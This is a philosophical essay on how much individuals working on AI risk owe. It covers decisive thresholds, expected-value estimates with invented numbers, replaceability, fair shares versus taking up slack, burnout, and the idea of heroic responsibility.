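Votes in legislatures and on company boards have obvious thresholds, as do some petitions. The UK Parliament considers a petition for debate when it reaches 100,000 signatures. A developer's safety policy may also require stronger safeguards once a model's score on a dangerous task passes a fixed level. If the score is close to that level, an evaluator's care in measuring it could determine whether the stronger safeguards are required. If the score is far below, the release will probably be the same however carefully the evaluator works.

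Other work has no visible threshold. A lecturer who teaches students to report bad results may gradually change what engineers expect of one another, and a journalist's article may make readers slightly more suspicious of a company's claims. Nobody could say which lecture or article was enough. Such changes may still lead to a vote or a resignation, so there can be later thresholds that the lecturer never sees.

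In the pharmacy case, the data worker ranks thousands of pairs of answers, and each ranking changes the model by a minute amount, like a pint poured into the cart. But the model's answer about the dose was either dangerous or safe, and the patient either lived or died. At some point a few different rankings would have changed the answer, even if nobody could ever find that point. Because a death is never an unnoticeable effect, most of the worst AI harms involve a threshold, and Budolfson's point about buffers matters more for them than the debate over unnoticeable effects. That debate matters more for gradual harms, such as a slow decline in how carefully people check what they read.

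### A calculation with invented numbers

Suppose an analyst at a public institute spends a year designing a safety test. She estimates a 1 in 1,000 chance that her work will decide whether the government makes companies use the test. If companies have to use it, the probability that AI kills all 8 billion people falls by 0.1 percentage points, say from 5% to 4.9%.

- If her work is decisive, it saves 8,000,000,000 × 0.001 = 8 million expected lives.
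- Before she knows whether it will be, the figure is 8,000,000 × 0.001 = 8,000 expected lives.

This is a very large benefit from a year's work, but the estimate depends entirely on numbers that nobody has measured. If her chance of being decisive were 1 in 100 million, like that of Parfit's voter, the same calculation would give 0.08 of a life.

She should also consider that the test might do harm. Companies might train their models to pass it and then release them with too much confidence. Suppose that, if her work is decisive, it has a 0.55 probability of lowering the risk by 0.1 percentage points and a 0.45 probability of raising it by the same amount. The expected benefit is 0.55 × 8,000 = 4,400 lives and the expected harm is 0.45 × 8,000 = 3,600 lives, so the net expected benefit is 800 lives.

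Each additional percentage point in the probability of harm lowers the expected number of lives saved by 160. At 0.50 the expected benefit is zero, and at 0.51 the year's work does more harm than good. An analyst who can't tell 0.45 from 0.51 doesn't know whether to start, and such misjudgments are easier to make alone. She would gain a lot by asking critics how the test could go wrong. If their advice reduced the probability of harm from 0.45 to 0.35, the expected number of lives saved would rise from 800 to 2,400, the same increase as if she had tripled her chance of being decisive.

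### Tiny chances of saving everyone

Leaving aside possible harm, the analyst has a one in a million chance of preventing the deaths of 8 billion people. Some thinkers would tell her to treat that chance as zero. In 1777 the naturalist Buffon proposed ignoring any probability below 1 in 10,000, because a healthy man of 56 doesn't worry about dying in the next day, although his chance of dying is about 1 in 10,000.

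People who refuse to ignore small chances face a different problem, which Nick Bostrom illustrated in *Pascal's Mugging* (2009). An unarmed mugger asks for his victim's wallet and offers to repay her tomorrow with an astronomical amount of happiness. She hardly believes him, but whatever small probability she gives to his story, he can promise enough that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value, even though doing so would be a mistake.

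Unlike the mugger's victim, the analyst is one of many people whose small chances add up to a larger one. If a thousand analysts each had an independent one in a million chance of preventing the catastrophe, together they would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance, which no sensible government would ignore. If they all followed Buffon's rule, none of them would act, and they would be making the same mistake as Parfit's nuclear engineers. But if a thousand people gave the mugger their wallets, they would still hardly improve anyone's prospects.

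So the chance gives the analyst a real reason to do the work, but not necessarily to organise her life around the number 8,000. She could have put her chance of being decisive at 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000 without contradicting any evidence, which would have given 80,000 lives or 80. If she always chose the project with the highest figure, she would end up working for whoever made the most extravagant guesses. The calculation is useful mainly for answering the claim that one person's chance is too small to matter. Among projects where her chance is large enough to matter, she would do better to choose by what she can check, such as whether officials have used the institute's earlier work and whether she is good at designing tests.

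### Who else would do it

The analyst's calculation also leaves out the other people who might design the test. Replaceability is the extent to which someone else would do the same work if a given person did not. Parfit describes a rescuer who can save either one person's life or another person's arm. If he knows that somebody else will save the life and that nobody else can save the arm, he should save the arm.

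Job applicants face a more complicated version of this choice. Suppose that Ana and Ben apply for the same evaluator job, in which Ana would find ten serious faults in a year and Ben eight. How much Ana would add by taking the job depends on this difference of two and also on what each of them would do without the job. Suppose that Ana would otherwise work for a small charity and find three faults, while Ben would go to a university and find five.

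| | Ana finds | Ben finds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana takes the job, and Ben goes to the university | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Ana withdraws, and Ben takes the job | 3 | 8 | 11 |

Ana therefore adds four to the total number of faults found by taking the job, twice her first estimate. Now suppose Ben would leave the field if he didn't get the job. The total is then ten if Ana takes it and still eleven if she withdraws, so withdrawing would be slightly better. If nobody else had been good enough and the employer would have left the post empty, Ana would add seven, the ten faults she would find in the job minus the three she would have found at the charity.

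Applicants rarely know any of these figures, although an employer can sometimes say how close the second-best candidate was. "Someone else would do it" is therefore a poor reason to give up useful work. It is a reason for Ana to look for a post that is hard to fill, or one where her rival would have other useful work to do if she took the post.

People also use replaceability to excuse harm. In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks helped make modern AI possible, left Google and told *The New York Times* that part of him regretted his life's work. He said he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that if he hadn't done it, somebody else would have.

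The excuse that somebody else would have done the same work depends on the facts, and it was unusually weak for Hinton because he worked on neural networks for decades when most of his field had little interest in them. Somebody else might have made the same discoveries eventually, but a delay of several years would have given governments and safety researchers more time. The excuse is stronger for the engineer in the pharmacy case, because his company could probably have found another competent engineer within weeks.

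Suppose the factual claim is true. Parfit imagines two people who shoot the same victim at the same moment, when either shot would have killed him. Neither makes a difference, given what the other does, yet both act wrongly. *Reasons and Persons* explains this by saying that they kill him together. But an engineer's potential replacement is only available to do the work, so it is odd to say that he and the engineer did the harm together. If exactly the same harm would have followed anyway, the engineer could not have protected the patient by refusing, which weakens one reason to refuse. He is still accountable under Kutz's principle, though, because it bases accountability on taking part.

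The excuse also applies only to the work itself. Someone who would be easy to replace as an engineer may still be the only person who has noticed a particular fault and can describe it to the manager. Hinton later warned the public about AI, and few people could have replaced him in that role because few had his standing. It is harder to say whether replaceability can justify taking a job at a frontier developer, because that depends on what else the employee could do there.

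### When help makes things worse

The 0.45 probability of harm in the analyst's calculation was invented, but useful safety work can have harmful side effects. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training method Matuschak complained about, is one example. The researcher Dan Hendrycks has warned that safety and general capabilities are often hard to separate, and that safety researchers should take care not to increase the risks from more powerful systems.

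A researcher who develops such a method may reply that companies would soon have found it anyway. This could be true, but then they would also have had its safety benefits without her, so she can't take credit for the benefits while dismissing the side effects as inevitable. Her effect on risk depends on how much sooner the method arrived because of her, and whether its earlier arrival improved safety more than it sped up development.

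Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, subtitled *A Climb to Armageddon?*, go much further and argue that safety measures may increase the danger in general. They imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her to climb higher but won't prevent the fall, so it is kinder to refuse and let her break a few bones now than to let her die later. Their argument about AI has four premises:

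1. An AI system will fail at some point, with a failure that kills at least 10,000 people.
2. The more powerful AI is expected to be when it first fails, the worse the world is expected to be.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at its first failure, because they postpone the failure.
4. People shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse.

Cappelen and colleagues present the conclusion that people should not provide safety measures as a puzzle rather than as policy advice, and they don't apply it to all safety measures. Sterilising surgical instruments, for example, doesn't obviously make them more dangerous over time.

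Cappelen and colleagues consider three kinds of reply. Optimists deny the first premise because safety might improve faster than danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues answer that safety always depends on fallible people and devices, and that near-perfect safety requires very fine control, which causing damage does not. They add that even if safety and danger were evenly matched, chance would eventually put danger ahead. These are reasons to expect perfect safety to be very difficult, but they fall well short of showing that a failure is certain.

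The argument holds even if the later failure is unlikely. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that without safety measures an early failure will kill 10,000 people, after which everyone stops building such systems. With safety measures, there is a 90% chance that nothing ever goes wrong and a 10% chance of a later failure that kills a billion. The expected number of deaths is 10,000 without the measures and 100 million with them, so having the measures is far worse than not having them, provided that the early failure really does make everyone stop.

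If development continues after the early failure, the comparison reverses. Without safety measures, the early failure kills 10,000 people and the later one kills a billion, while with the measures the expected number of deaths is still 100 million. So the argument depends heavily on what companies and governments would do after a disaster.

A second kind of reply, which Cappelen and colleagues call holism, is about what happens after the first failure. In one version, people learn from each failure. Cappelen and colleagues answer that if chalk is a bad idea for one climb, it is a bad idea for every climb. But a climber who falls has to start again from the ground, while a company that has had an accident still has its chips, its staff and most of what it learned, so its next attempt can start close to where the last one ended.

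In an example used for another version of holism, a terrorist plans to destroy a village, then a town and then a city, and only the village can be saved. Saving it is plainly right, even though the first attack is then the worse one on the town. Cappelen and colleagues accept this but reply that, with AI, nobody can be sure that the later disasters will come anyway. An early disaster might lead people to protect themselves against the next one, and a record without accidents might attract investment that brings the final disaster forward. They concede that the overall effect is complicated. Someone who withholds a safety measure in the hope of a useful small disaster would therefore be accepting thousands of deaths for a very uncertain benefit.

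The third kind of reply is mitigation, which aims to reduce the damage from a failure, much as a net protects a falling climber. Cappelen and colleagues do not object to ordinary mitigation, such as an antiviral drug against a virus that an AI system is about to spread, unless it encourages faster development. They doubt that it could work against a very powerful system, because undoing damage is harder than causing it. They accept that some measures both make failure less likely and limit its damage. Handles fixed to the cliff make a fall less likely, and the climber can also grab them on the way down. They may therefore be worth providing even if she climbs higher because of them.

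The argument is more convincing as advice about which safety work to choose than as a case against safety work. A training method that makes a model just reliable enough to sell, but not safe in the situations that matter most, is rather like chalk. A test that causes a company to delay a release is more like persuading the climber to come down, an option the four premises leave out. Cappelen and colleagues do mention, among the replies that still need exploring, that people might choose not to build very powerful systems. The same piece of work can have either effect. If the evaluator in the pharmacy case reports that nobody has tested the model on drug doses, and the manager holds it back from medical customers, her report reduces the danger. If he instead uses her other results to reassure those customers and sells it to them, her work adds to the danger.

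## How much can be asked of someone when others do too little?

Suppose an evaluator's work reduces AI risk, and she goes home at six when she could have stayed until nine. Many other people who could help are doing nothing. According to the argument, she should contribute as long as the burden on her is reasonable. How large a burden is reasonable, and does it grow because others do nothing to help?

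### Singer's two principles

In November 1971, nine million refugees from East Bengal were short of food and shelter. Keeping them alive for a year would cost about £464 million, and donors had given about £65 million. *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (Singer, 1972) argued that people in rich countries were wrong not to give far more. Its strong principle is that people ought to prevent something bad whenever they can do so without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance. Its weaker principle covers only very bad things that people can prevent without sacrificing anything morally significant.

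Both principles require a passer-by to wade into a shallow pond and save a drowning child, because muddy clothes are not morally significant. They differ over larger sacrifices. If saving a stranger meant giving up a close friendship, the weak principle would probably permit refusing. The strong one would permit it only if the friendship mattered about as much as the stranger's life.

Singer thought the strong principle was correct. It requires people to give until giving more would cause them or their dependants as much suffering as it relieved, which would leave them nearly as poor as the refugees. He also accepted that people ought to be "working full time" to relieve such suffering. In a later postscript he conceded that the weak principle makes the duty too easy to avoid, since a reader could decide that fashionable clothes are morally significant.

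Famine relief has a target, but someone who believes that an AI catastrophe is near has none, because more work might always lower the risk a little further. The analyst in the earlier calculation expected her year's work to save 800 lives, after allowing for possible harm. If she works 2,000 hours a year, that is 0.4 of a life per hour, so if she spent three of those hours at dinner with friends, she would save 1.2 fewer lives in expectation. The numbers were invented, but anyone who believes something like them will struggle to see an evening off as comparably important.

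People may even have to give up other good causes. In *What does the future ask of us?*, Mogensen notes that philosophers usually illustrate the demands of utilitarianism with the duty to help very poor people. He suggests that utilitarianism may rule out that duty in favour of work on the long-run course of civilisation.

### Ten people and a hundred hours

Murphy (2000), in *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory*, objects to principles that require more of people when others do too little, because they are unfair to those who comply rather than because they demand a lot. He sees beneficence as a shared project in which each person owes a fair share. That share is what they would have to do if everyone with the same duty did their part, and it does not grow when others do nothing.

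Suppose ten evaluators at rival companies agree to write the standard test for drug doses. The work will take 100 hours, and because they are equally able and equally busy, each owes 10. Then five of them do nothing. Murphy would say that each of the other five still owes only 10 hours, which leaves the test half written. Someone who believes in taking up the slack would say that each now owes up to 20.

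| Evaluators who are willing | Hours each owes on the fair-share view | Hours the test gets | Hours each owes if they take up all the slack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| 5 | 10 | 50 | 20 |
| 2 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 100 |

The last column gives upper limits, since most people who believe in taking up the slack also think the burden can become unreasonable. People can still owe a lot under the fair-share view. If the test took 10,000 hours, each evaluator would owe 1,000.

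Singer had already discussed an argument like Murphy's, that he need give only £5 because the refugees would have enough if everyone in his position gave that much. He replied that this follows only if the others do give, and they don't. He also accepted that if many people are about to give, each of them owes less, and nobody has to give more than is still needed. A willing evaluator should therefore find out what her colleagues are doing before she cancels her holiday.

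Murphy does not think requiring more of the willing is unfair in the standard sense, because the requirement is the same for everyone. Horton (2011), in *Fairness and Fair Shares*, responds with the example of a prison warden who promises a prisoner extra rations for a month's extra work, then demands a second month. The warden would still be unfair if he cheated every prisoner this way. Horton seems right, so the five willing evaluators have a real complaint, but it is less clear whether it excuses them from finishing the test.

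### Idle bystanders at the pond

Singer thinks it is absurd to suppose that he would be less obliged to save a drowning child if other people stood equally close and did nothing. The fair-share view is easier to test with two children. In an example Horton discusses, Jane and John come upon two drowning children, and each could save one with little sacrifice. Jane saves one and John refuses to help. According to Horton, Murphy accepts that Jane need not save the second child.

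The view that people need only do their fair share is harder to believe when the numbers are larger. *Give Till It Hurts?* describes the philosopher Richard Arneson's example of a hundred people drowning near a hundred bystanders and a hundred life-preservers. The fair share of Mel, one of the bystanders, is to throw one. On that view, if the others do nothing, he could stop there and watch ninety-nine people drown beside a pile of life-preservers. But if Mel should not suffer for other people's failings, neither should the people in the water, as *fair shares and others responsibilities* (2008) points out, and they have far more to lose.

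Horton keeps the objection from fairness but lets its strength vary. A child's life easily outweighs it when the second rescue would only get Jane's coat wet. The objection gets stronger as the extra burden grows, and at some point it may be decisive even though the benefit to others is still great. For the evaluators, having to work ten more hours spread over two months would be a weak excuse, but having to work ninety more might be a good one for the last willing person.

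David Miller, a political theorist at Oxford, takes a position between Murphy's and Singer's in *The Nature and Limits of the Duty of Rescue*. He holds that when several rescuers are present, the duty belongs first to the group, which must divide it fairly. Justice then requires each person to do their own part and no more. If four of five rescuers walk away from five victims, the fifth does not inherit their duties of justice, but he has a very strong reason, and often a humanitarian duty, to save the other four victims too. Others generally may not force him to carry out such a duty. If he doesn't carry it out, he is morally at fault, but the victims can't say that he wronged them.

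Miller's example of a lifeguard is close to the situation of people without a leading role. A bather is in trouble, and the lifeguard says he will help when he has finished his beer and sandwich. A bystander who swims out is doing the lifeguard's job. She would have been entitled to force him to go, if she had the power, and she can demand compensation from him afterwards, but she should still swim out. If this is right, a manager's or regulator's neglect doesn't excuse an engineer who could easily prevent the harm from doing so, although most of the blame belongs to the manager or regulator.

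Finley (2023), in *Slack Taking and Burden Dumping*, goes further than Miller and holds that a rescuer who could reasonably save another child, and doesn't, wrongs that child. He attributes the unfairness to the people who shirk, who wrong both those they fail to rescue and those who have to do the extra work. If one of the five idle evaluators had joined in, each of the willing five would have worked 16 hours and 40 minutes instead of 20 hours. Finley is inclined to agree with the philosopher Anja Karnein that this unfairness does not reduce the duty to take up the slack, but should count towards what the shirkers owe the people who did the work for them.

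Miller, Finley and Horton would all tell Jane to save the second child. They disagree about who could complain if she didn't, and about whether unfairness can ever excuse her. Murphy's view looks wrong, at least when the extra burden is small. It is less clear that the pond is a good model for AI risk. Miller thinks that the duty of rescue normally depends on the rescuer being physically close to the victim, and he denies that philosophers can extend it to global poverty as easily as Singer does. The patients whom a dose test might save are strangers to the evaluators, and some may not have been born yet. Miller's objection is weaker for the ten evaluators, because they promised each other to do the work.

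### Adding up the sacrifices

Someone who does more because others do too little still needs to know when to stop. *The Moral Demands of Affluence*, Brand-Ballard's review of Garrett Cullity's 2004 book of the same name, explains Cullity's distinction between two ways of counting a helper's sacrifices. An iterative approach treats each person in need as if they were the first, so it counts only the sacrifice the next rescue requires. An aggregative approach also counts what the helper has already given up.

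The difference is large for anyone whose work is never finished. One more hour of work this evening is a small sacrifice, and so is one tomorrow. Over thirty years, an extra hour every day adds up to almost 11,000 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. On the iterative approach, the evaluator never has a good reason to refuse the next hour, but on the aggregative approach she can refuse because all those hours together would mean losing friendships and missing her children's bedtimes.

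Cullity accepts the second approach only after weighing the alternatives. He rejects fair shares because the people who are still willing to help can form a new group and divide the remaining work among themselves. For the ten evaluators, the new fair share would be 20 hours. He also thinks the iterative approach has force, because a drowning man needs help just as badly if his rescuer has already saved someone else.

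Cullity's argument against the extreme demand starts from one reason for saving a person's life, which is that they have friends, projects and a community to go back to. But if morality required everyone to give up such things as far as they could bear, it would be wrong for the person to go back to them. Cullity thinks nobody can have a duty to help others get what it would be wrong for them to have, just as nobody ought to repair a gangster's jammed gun. The extreme demand would therefore remove a reason for rescuing people that it depends on. He concludes that people may pursue such goods themselves, and in *Requirement* (2004), a chapter of the book, he describes this view as "not puritanical" but still demanding.

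Brand-Ballard doubts that Cullity's argument works. A gangster's aims are wrong in themselves, whereas a man who sees his friends too often is at worst neglecting something more important, so his friendships could still give others some reason to save him. The objection is fair, but there is a simpler reason to add up sacrifices. Giving up thirty years of evenings is a serious loss to a person, even if giving up any one evening is not.

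### People who say it was only their duty

If there is a limit, work beyond it is supererogatory, meaning good but not required. On this view, the evaluator who has done a great deal may go on, and her colleagues should be grateful, but nobody may reproach her for stopping. Often, though, the people who give the most don't describe their own work this way. Weigel's *Supererogatory Duties and Caregiver Heroic Testimony* discusses nurses in the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic and people who look after relatives with late-stage Alzheimer's disease. Many of them refuse to be called heroes and say they only did their duty.

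Weigel thinks carers who reject praise for their sacrifice are protesting, because the praise draws attention away from the hospitals and governments that made the sacrifice necessary. Weigel rejects the explanation that they are being modest, since many of the nurses were angry, and one said, "I don't need a compliment; I need safe staffing". Weigel also rejects the explanation that they are mistaken about what morality requires, since other people would have blamed them if they had walked away.

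Weigel also wants to say that the carers both did their duty and went beyond it. She borrows an account from the philosopher Dale Dorsey, who distinguishes what morality requires from what a person must do all things considered, including their own welfare. A nurse without protective equipment may have a moral duty to stay and yet be justified, all things considered, in leaving. If she stays, her act is both morally required and supererogatory. The account is controversial. Alfred Archer argues that it can't explain why it would be wrong to demand that a soldier throw himself on a grenade.

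Weigel's explanation of the anger does not depend on Dorsey, and it applies readily to AI companies. If an evaluator works through the night because her managers allowed four days for a three-week test, calling her dedicated is an easy way to avoid changing the schedule. How much more she should give is then partly the wrong question, and her colleagues would do better to ask for the full three weeks.

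### Knowledge, skill and past work

Finley lists four things that determine what each rescuer owes: their abilities, the size of the need, the burden they can reasonably bear, and how much others can be expected to do. Suppose three children are drowning and there are two swimmers, one of whom could save two children as easily as the other could save one. The stronger swimmer should save two. More skilled people should therefore get more done, without necessarily having to sacrifice more. An evaluator who works twice as fast as her colleagues might owe twice as much of the testing, while working the same ten hours as they do.

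Knowledge can enlarge a duty too. Weigel reports Vanessa Carbonell's view that what people are obliged to do depends partly on what they know, so those who see a need most clearly, such as carers, may be right to call their sacrifices duties. Weigel objects that this makes the sacrifices look trivial, but a real duty can still demand a great deal. A more awkward result is that an engineer could keep his duties small by never reading the safety reports. Miller thinks people who avoid places where they might have to rescue someone breach no duty to the victims, but he calls such a person "something of a moral louse". An engineer whose job includes reading the reports has less of an excuse. Barry makes the related point in *How Much for the Child?* (2012) that someone with a special duty to a child would have to make quite a large sacrifice to save him.

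Past work on AI creates a different kind of duty. Miller imagines that Ben and Charles borrow Mary's car and accidentally damage it. They owe her the repair because they borrowed the car, whether or not they are good mechanics. An engineer who spent ten years making models more powerful may similarly have a duty to help reduce the danger, even if he was never careless. But the size of his duty depends on his part in creating the danger, just as Charles still owes only half the repair if Ben refuses to pay.

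### What people cannot do

Philosophers say that "ought implies can", meaning that nobody can have a duty to do the impossible. Finley applies this to a swimmer who could not have saved all three children however hard she tried. Severe depression may leave an evaluator unable to concentrate for ten hours, just as an injury may leave a swimmer unable to swim. Someone with no savings and rent to pay can't take six months of unpaid work.

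Dependants are a little different. A father could leave his small son alone and go to a meeting, but he can't go and also look after his son, which he already has a duty to do. Miller says that a rescuer who saves one of two victims permissibly becomes unable to save the other, unlike a man who handcuffs himself to a tree to avoid having to rescue someone. The father is like the rescuer. An engineer who takes on a huge mortgage so that he can never afford to resign is closer to the man at the tree.

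Most excuses for not doing more are about how much a person would have to give up, rather than whether they could do it. A healthy, well-paid engineer can usually give another evening, so it would be clearer for him to say that it's too great a sacrifice than that he can't.

### Exhaustion and stepping back

People who work on AI risk discuss burnout, though it is hard to say how common it is among them. When Elmore described feeling that saving the world was her own job, she was partly warning about burnout. Others advise people who are cramming AI research out of panic to stop and look for useful work outside research. This advice is sensible even for someone who accepts Singer's strong principle. Singer allowed that people who wear themselves out become less effective, though he thought they should still prevent as much suffering as they could.

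Overwork could reduce the good the analyst does. Suppose she works 20% longer, or an extra day a week, which raises her chance of being decisive by 20%, but tiredness raises the probability of harm from 0.45 to 0.48. Her expected benefit falls by more than half, from 800 lives to (0.52 − 0.48) × 9,600 = 384.

Someone who expects a catastrophe within two years may reply that she doesn't need to last longer than that. This reasonably answers the worry that she will be unable to work in five years, but not the worry about mistakes, because a tired analyst makes them now. Others may use exhaustion as an excuse when they are only bored. Colleagues often can't tell the difference, and even the person herself may not be sure.

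Stepping back leaves more work for other people, but on Finley's account it treats them unfairly only if the failure to help is blameworthy, and failing to help because of illness isn't. If one of the ten evaluators falls ill and tells the others on the first day, the remaining nine can divide the test again at about eleven hours each. If she could have told them then but says nothing until the last week, they will have to cover her ten hours at short notice, and they could fairly complain about her silence, though not about her illness.

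## Should anyone take responsibility for the whole outcome?

Suppose an evaluator has done her fair share of the dose test and some of her colleagues' shares, and the test still isn't finished. Most philosophers who write about rescue would say she may stop at some point. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to warn that advanced AI could kill everyone, wrote a novel whose hero would tell her to carry on.

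Yudkowsky published the novel, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, online as fan fiction between 2010 and 2015. LessWrong's *Heroic Responsibility*, a reference page on the forum he founded, reproduces the key passage from chapter 75. Hermione is trying to protect other girls from bullies at school, and Harry thinks she is treating her job as done once she has told a teacher. He describes a stricter standard, heroic responsibility, under which "whatever happens, no matter what, it's always your fault". Her job would not be done until the girls were permanently safe, and she could not use the school rules, someone else being in charge, or having tried her best as an excuse.

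### The owner and the intern

*Heroic Responsibility* (John Wentworth, 2025) explains the idea to people who don't know the novel. Wentworth, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want), imagines that he owns a car dealership. A customer complains about a faulty part, and the sales department passes the complaint to the legal department, which passes it to the garage. Handling it is no department's job, so it is Wentworth's job as the owner. If Bob, whom he hired to place advertisements, doesn't place them, that is Wentworth's problem too. It is still his problem if he hires an outside agency and its departments pass his complaint around in the same way. Whoever is at fault, he will lose the money, so if nobody else is actually going to solve a problem, solving it is his job.

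Several readers objected that everyone already expects this of an owner. They wanted an example of someone who takes on a problem that nobody expects them to solve, and one suggested an intern in the legal department. The intern notices the complaint going round, visits the head of each department and tells them that they need to decide who will deal with it. She can't give any of them an order, but she can make it hard for them to keep assuming that somebody else is dealing with it. Her position is much closer than the owner's to that of people who don't lead.

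Another reader pointed out that the world contains countless problems that nobody is going to solve, and asked whether all of them were now his job. He was told that people choose whether to take on heroic responsibility. A manager may take it on for her business but not for the rest of the world, and someone who leaves a problem alone hasn't failed in any responsibility. Secular Solstice's *Does Somebody Have To*, a speech in praise of people who step forward in this way, raises the prior question of whether somebody really has to.

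This answer makes heroic responsibility much more reasonable, but it also means that the idea can't establish a duty to help. If people choose their own heroic responsibilities, an engineer who has never chosen to care about AI risk can't be neglecting one. The idea then describes only how to pursue a goal that someone has already adopted.

Harry's claim about fault is harder to defend. If Hermione did everything she could and a bully attacked someone anyway, the bully would be to blame. One of Wentworth's readers therefore separates heroic responsibility as a way of acting from heroic responsibility as a belief about blame, and thinks only the first is defensible. He uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory that divides the credit for a joint result by averaging what each person adds over every order in which the group could have formed. If all five of Parfit's rescuers had raised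 the miners together, each would get a fifth of the credit, and anyone who claimed all of it would be wrong. But none of them could work out from that share what to do next.

The belief about blame can also do harm. Another reader describes a friendship in which the other person threatened suicide and told him that it would be his fault if her life was ruined. He got out only by deciding that he was not ultimately responsible. Someone replied that a responsibility isn't heroic if another person pushes it onto you. That sounds right, but Harry doesn't make that exception in his speech. Employers could also push it onto people. One reader imagines a company that adopts heroic responsibility as a corporate value, and employees who see it as a way to get more work out of them for less pay.

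Some critics use the term for a different belief. *Freaking out about x-risk doesn't help* applies it to people who think there must be some way for them to fix the whole problem single-handedly. The intern thinks only that the complaint will go unanswered unless somebody makes the department heads talk, and she is probably right.

### A clerk at a shipping company

The best real example from the discussion of Wentworth's essay is E. D. Morel. In 1891 Morel became a clerk at Elder Dempster, a Liverpool shipping company that carried cargo to and from the Congo Free State, the private colony of King Leopold II of Belgium. By the end of the decade he had noticed that the ships came back full of rubber and ivory but went out carrying weapons and very few goods that could have paid for them. Morel concluded that people were gathering the rubber at gunpoint.

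It wasn't Morel's job to notice this. He raised it with the head of the company, got nowhere, and left in 1901 to write about the Congo full time. In 1904 he helped found the Congo Reform Association, which campaigned in Britain and abroad, and in 1908 the Belgian state took the colony from Leopold. Forced labour didn't stop at once, so even Morel didn't secure the whole outcome, but he did more than most people with far more authority.

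Morel showed that a person without a leading role can do more than assigned tasks, but he is a weaker example of someone who took everything on himself. Missionaries in the Congo supplied him with testimony, and Roger Casement, a British consul, investigated there and reported to the government. Morel's own contribution began with trade records, which suited his background as a shipping clerk, and other people could check his figures.

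Another problem is that people choose such examples because they turned out well. *Heroic responsibility is morally neutral* (2025), a reply to Wentworth by a writer who signs as "Dumbledore's Army", points out that Martin Luther King could have decided he was only one minister in one church, and that Osama bin Laden could have decided that leading a holy war wasn't his job. Two people with heroic responsibility can even work against each other, as when one campaigner will do whatever it takes to get houses built and a neighbour will do whatever it takes to stop them. The writer advises judging the goal before cheering on the person pursuing it. That helps a spectator more than it helps the person with the goal, who has presumably already judged it, perhaps badly.

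### What it would do to a hospital

Miranda Dixon-Luinenburg was an intensive care nurse in 2014 when she asked how Harry's standard would affect a hospital ward. One of her patients, who weighed 600 pounds, was in heart failure, and fluid was backing up into his lungs. The drugs that might have drained it could destroy his kidneys. Putting him on a ventilator would probably have kept him in hospital for six months, so the doctor delayed it. Dixon-Luinenburg could see that the doctor had good reasons, and it wasn't clear that she knew better. A nurse who took Harry literally could not have simply deferred to the doctor, because Harry doesn't accept someone else being in charge as an excuse.

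She was more worried about her colleagues, who were competent and cared about their patients. She predicted that if she told them about heroic responsibility, they would either think she had a low opinion of them and go back to what they were doing, or accept the idea and burn out. So she decided not to tell them. This bothered her, because she distrusted advice that was good for her but bad for other nurses.

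She also quoted the psychiatrist Scott Alexander on how a hospital works. As a junior doctor, he takes a strange test result to a specialist, who knows almost nothing about the patient but tells him which scan to order. A technician does the scan without quite knowing why. A second specialist names a drug, a pharmacist works out the dose, and a nurse who has heard none of this gives it to the patient. The patient gets better, although nobody understands the whole process.

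People who have to work together like this need to know who is responsible for what. One reader argued that heroic responsibility would make it impossible to hold anyone to account. If Alice makes a mistake, nobody could blame her without also blaming Bob for failing to notice it, and then Carol and Dan, so the hospital would have deliberately created the problem of many hands. Another reader said the heroically responsible person resembles a new programmer at a software company who wants everyone to switch to a different language but hasn't found out what already depends on the old one.

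Defenders replied that a nurse who really took responsibility for the whole hospital would consider the damage done by constant second-guessing, and would often have to let somebody make a mistake. This reply is consistent, but it means she would behave like any other sensible nurse nearly all the time. She would act differently only on the rare occasions when the usual process was about to fail and she could tell.

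For those occasions, one reader proposed subsidiarity, the principle that a problem belongs first to the people closest to it who are able to deal with it. A nurse watches the patient for hours while the doctor sees him for minutes, so she should ask the doctor what to expect if the diagnosis is right and what she would see if it were wrong. The doctor still decides, but the nurse can reopen the decision if she sees signs that the diagnosis is wrong. The evaluator in the pharmacy case could do much the same by asking the manager, before she starts testing, which results would make him hold the model back.

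Hospitals are an imperfect comparison for AI companies. Nurses and doctors know from long experience which routines keep patients alive, and a nurse who ignores one will usually make things worse. In the pharmacy case, nobody at the company had the job of testing drug doses, so an evaluator who took it on would have disrupted very little. But another kind of heroism is common in badly run organisations, where the same people rescue every project at the last minute, which allows the bad planning to continue. The evaluator did this when she worked through the night to meet her managers' deadline.

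### Supporting roles

Dixon-Luinenburg (2015) says in *The Importance of Sidekicks* that she had trouble wanting to be ambitious and took this for a failure of rationality, until a friend suggested that she might be like Samwise, the loyal companion who gets Frodo to the end of his journey in *The Lord of the Rings*. Many people told her that they felt the same. She argues that heroes succeed more often with capable people beside them, and that such people are even scarcer than heroes. She also rejects the assumption that anyone who prefers a supporting role must lack confidence. Yudkowsky replied that he endorsed the role, and he apologised for any part he had played in making people focus too much on heroes.

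An operations manager at a safety institute could reasonably find this a relief, since recruiting good researchers may reduce AI risk more than doing mediocre research herself. But a supporter has to choose whom to support. Dixon-Luinenburg promises to stick by her Frodo "whatever it takes" once he has convinced her that the work is valuable and that he is the right person to do it. This promise would be dangerous at a frontier developer, because the work can change afterwards. Her friend Sarah Constantin points out that Sam isn't blindly loyal. He stands up to Frodo and keeps the mission going when Frodo is ruining it. So Sam is loyal to the mission, and he has to keep judging whether Frodo still serves it.

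Some of Wentworth's readers think that good supporters also need heroic responsibility, but for something smaller than the whole outcome. They say the employees an owner values most are those who finish a task despite any obstacles, without the owner having to think about it again. Wentworth agrees that such people are extremely valuable, but adds that the average person who prefers a supporting role isn't one of them. On these readers' view, the evaluator is responsible for the question of whether the model is safe to ask about drugs, and her job doesn't end when she reports that nobody tested it. She would also make sure the manager understood this and find out whether anyone was going to do the test.

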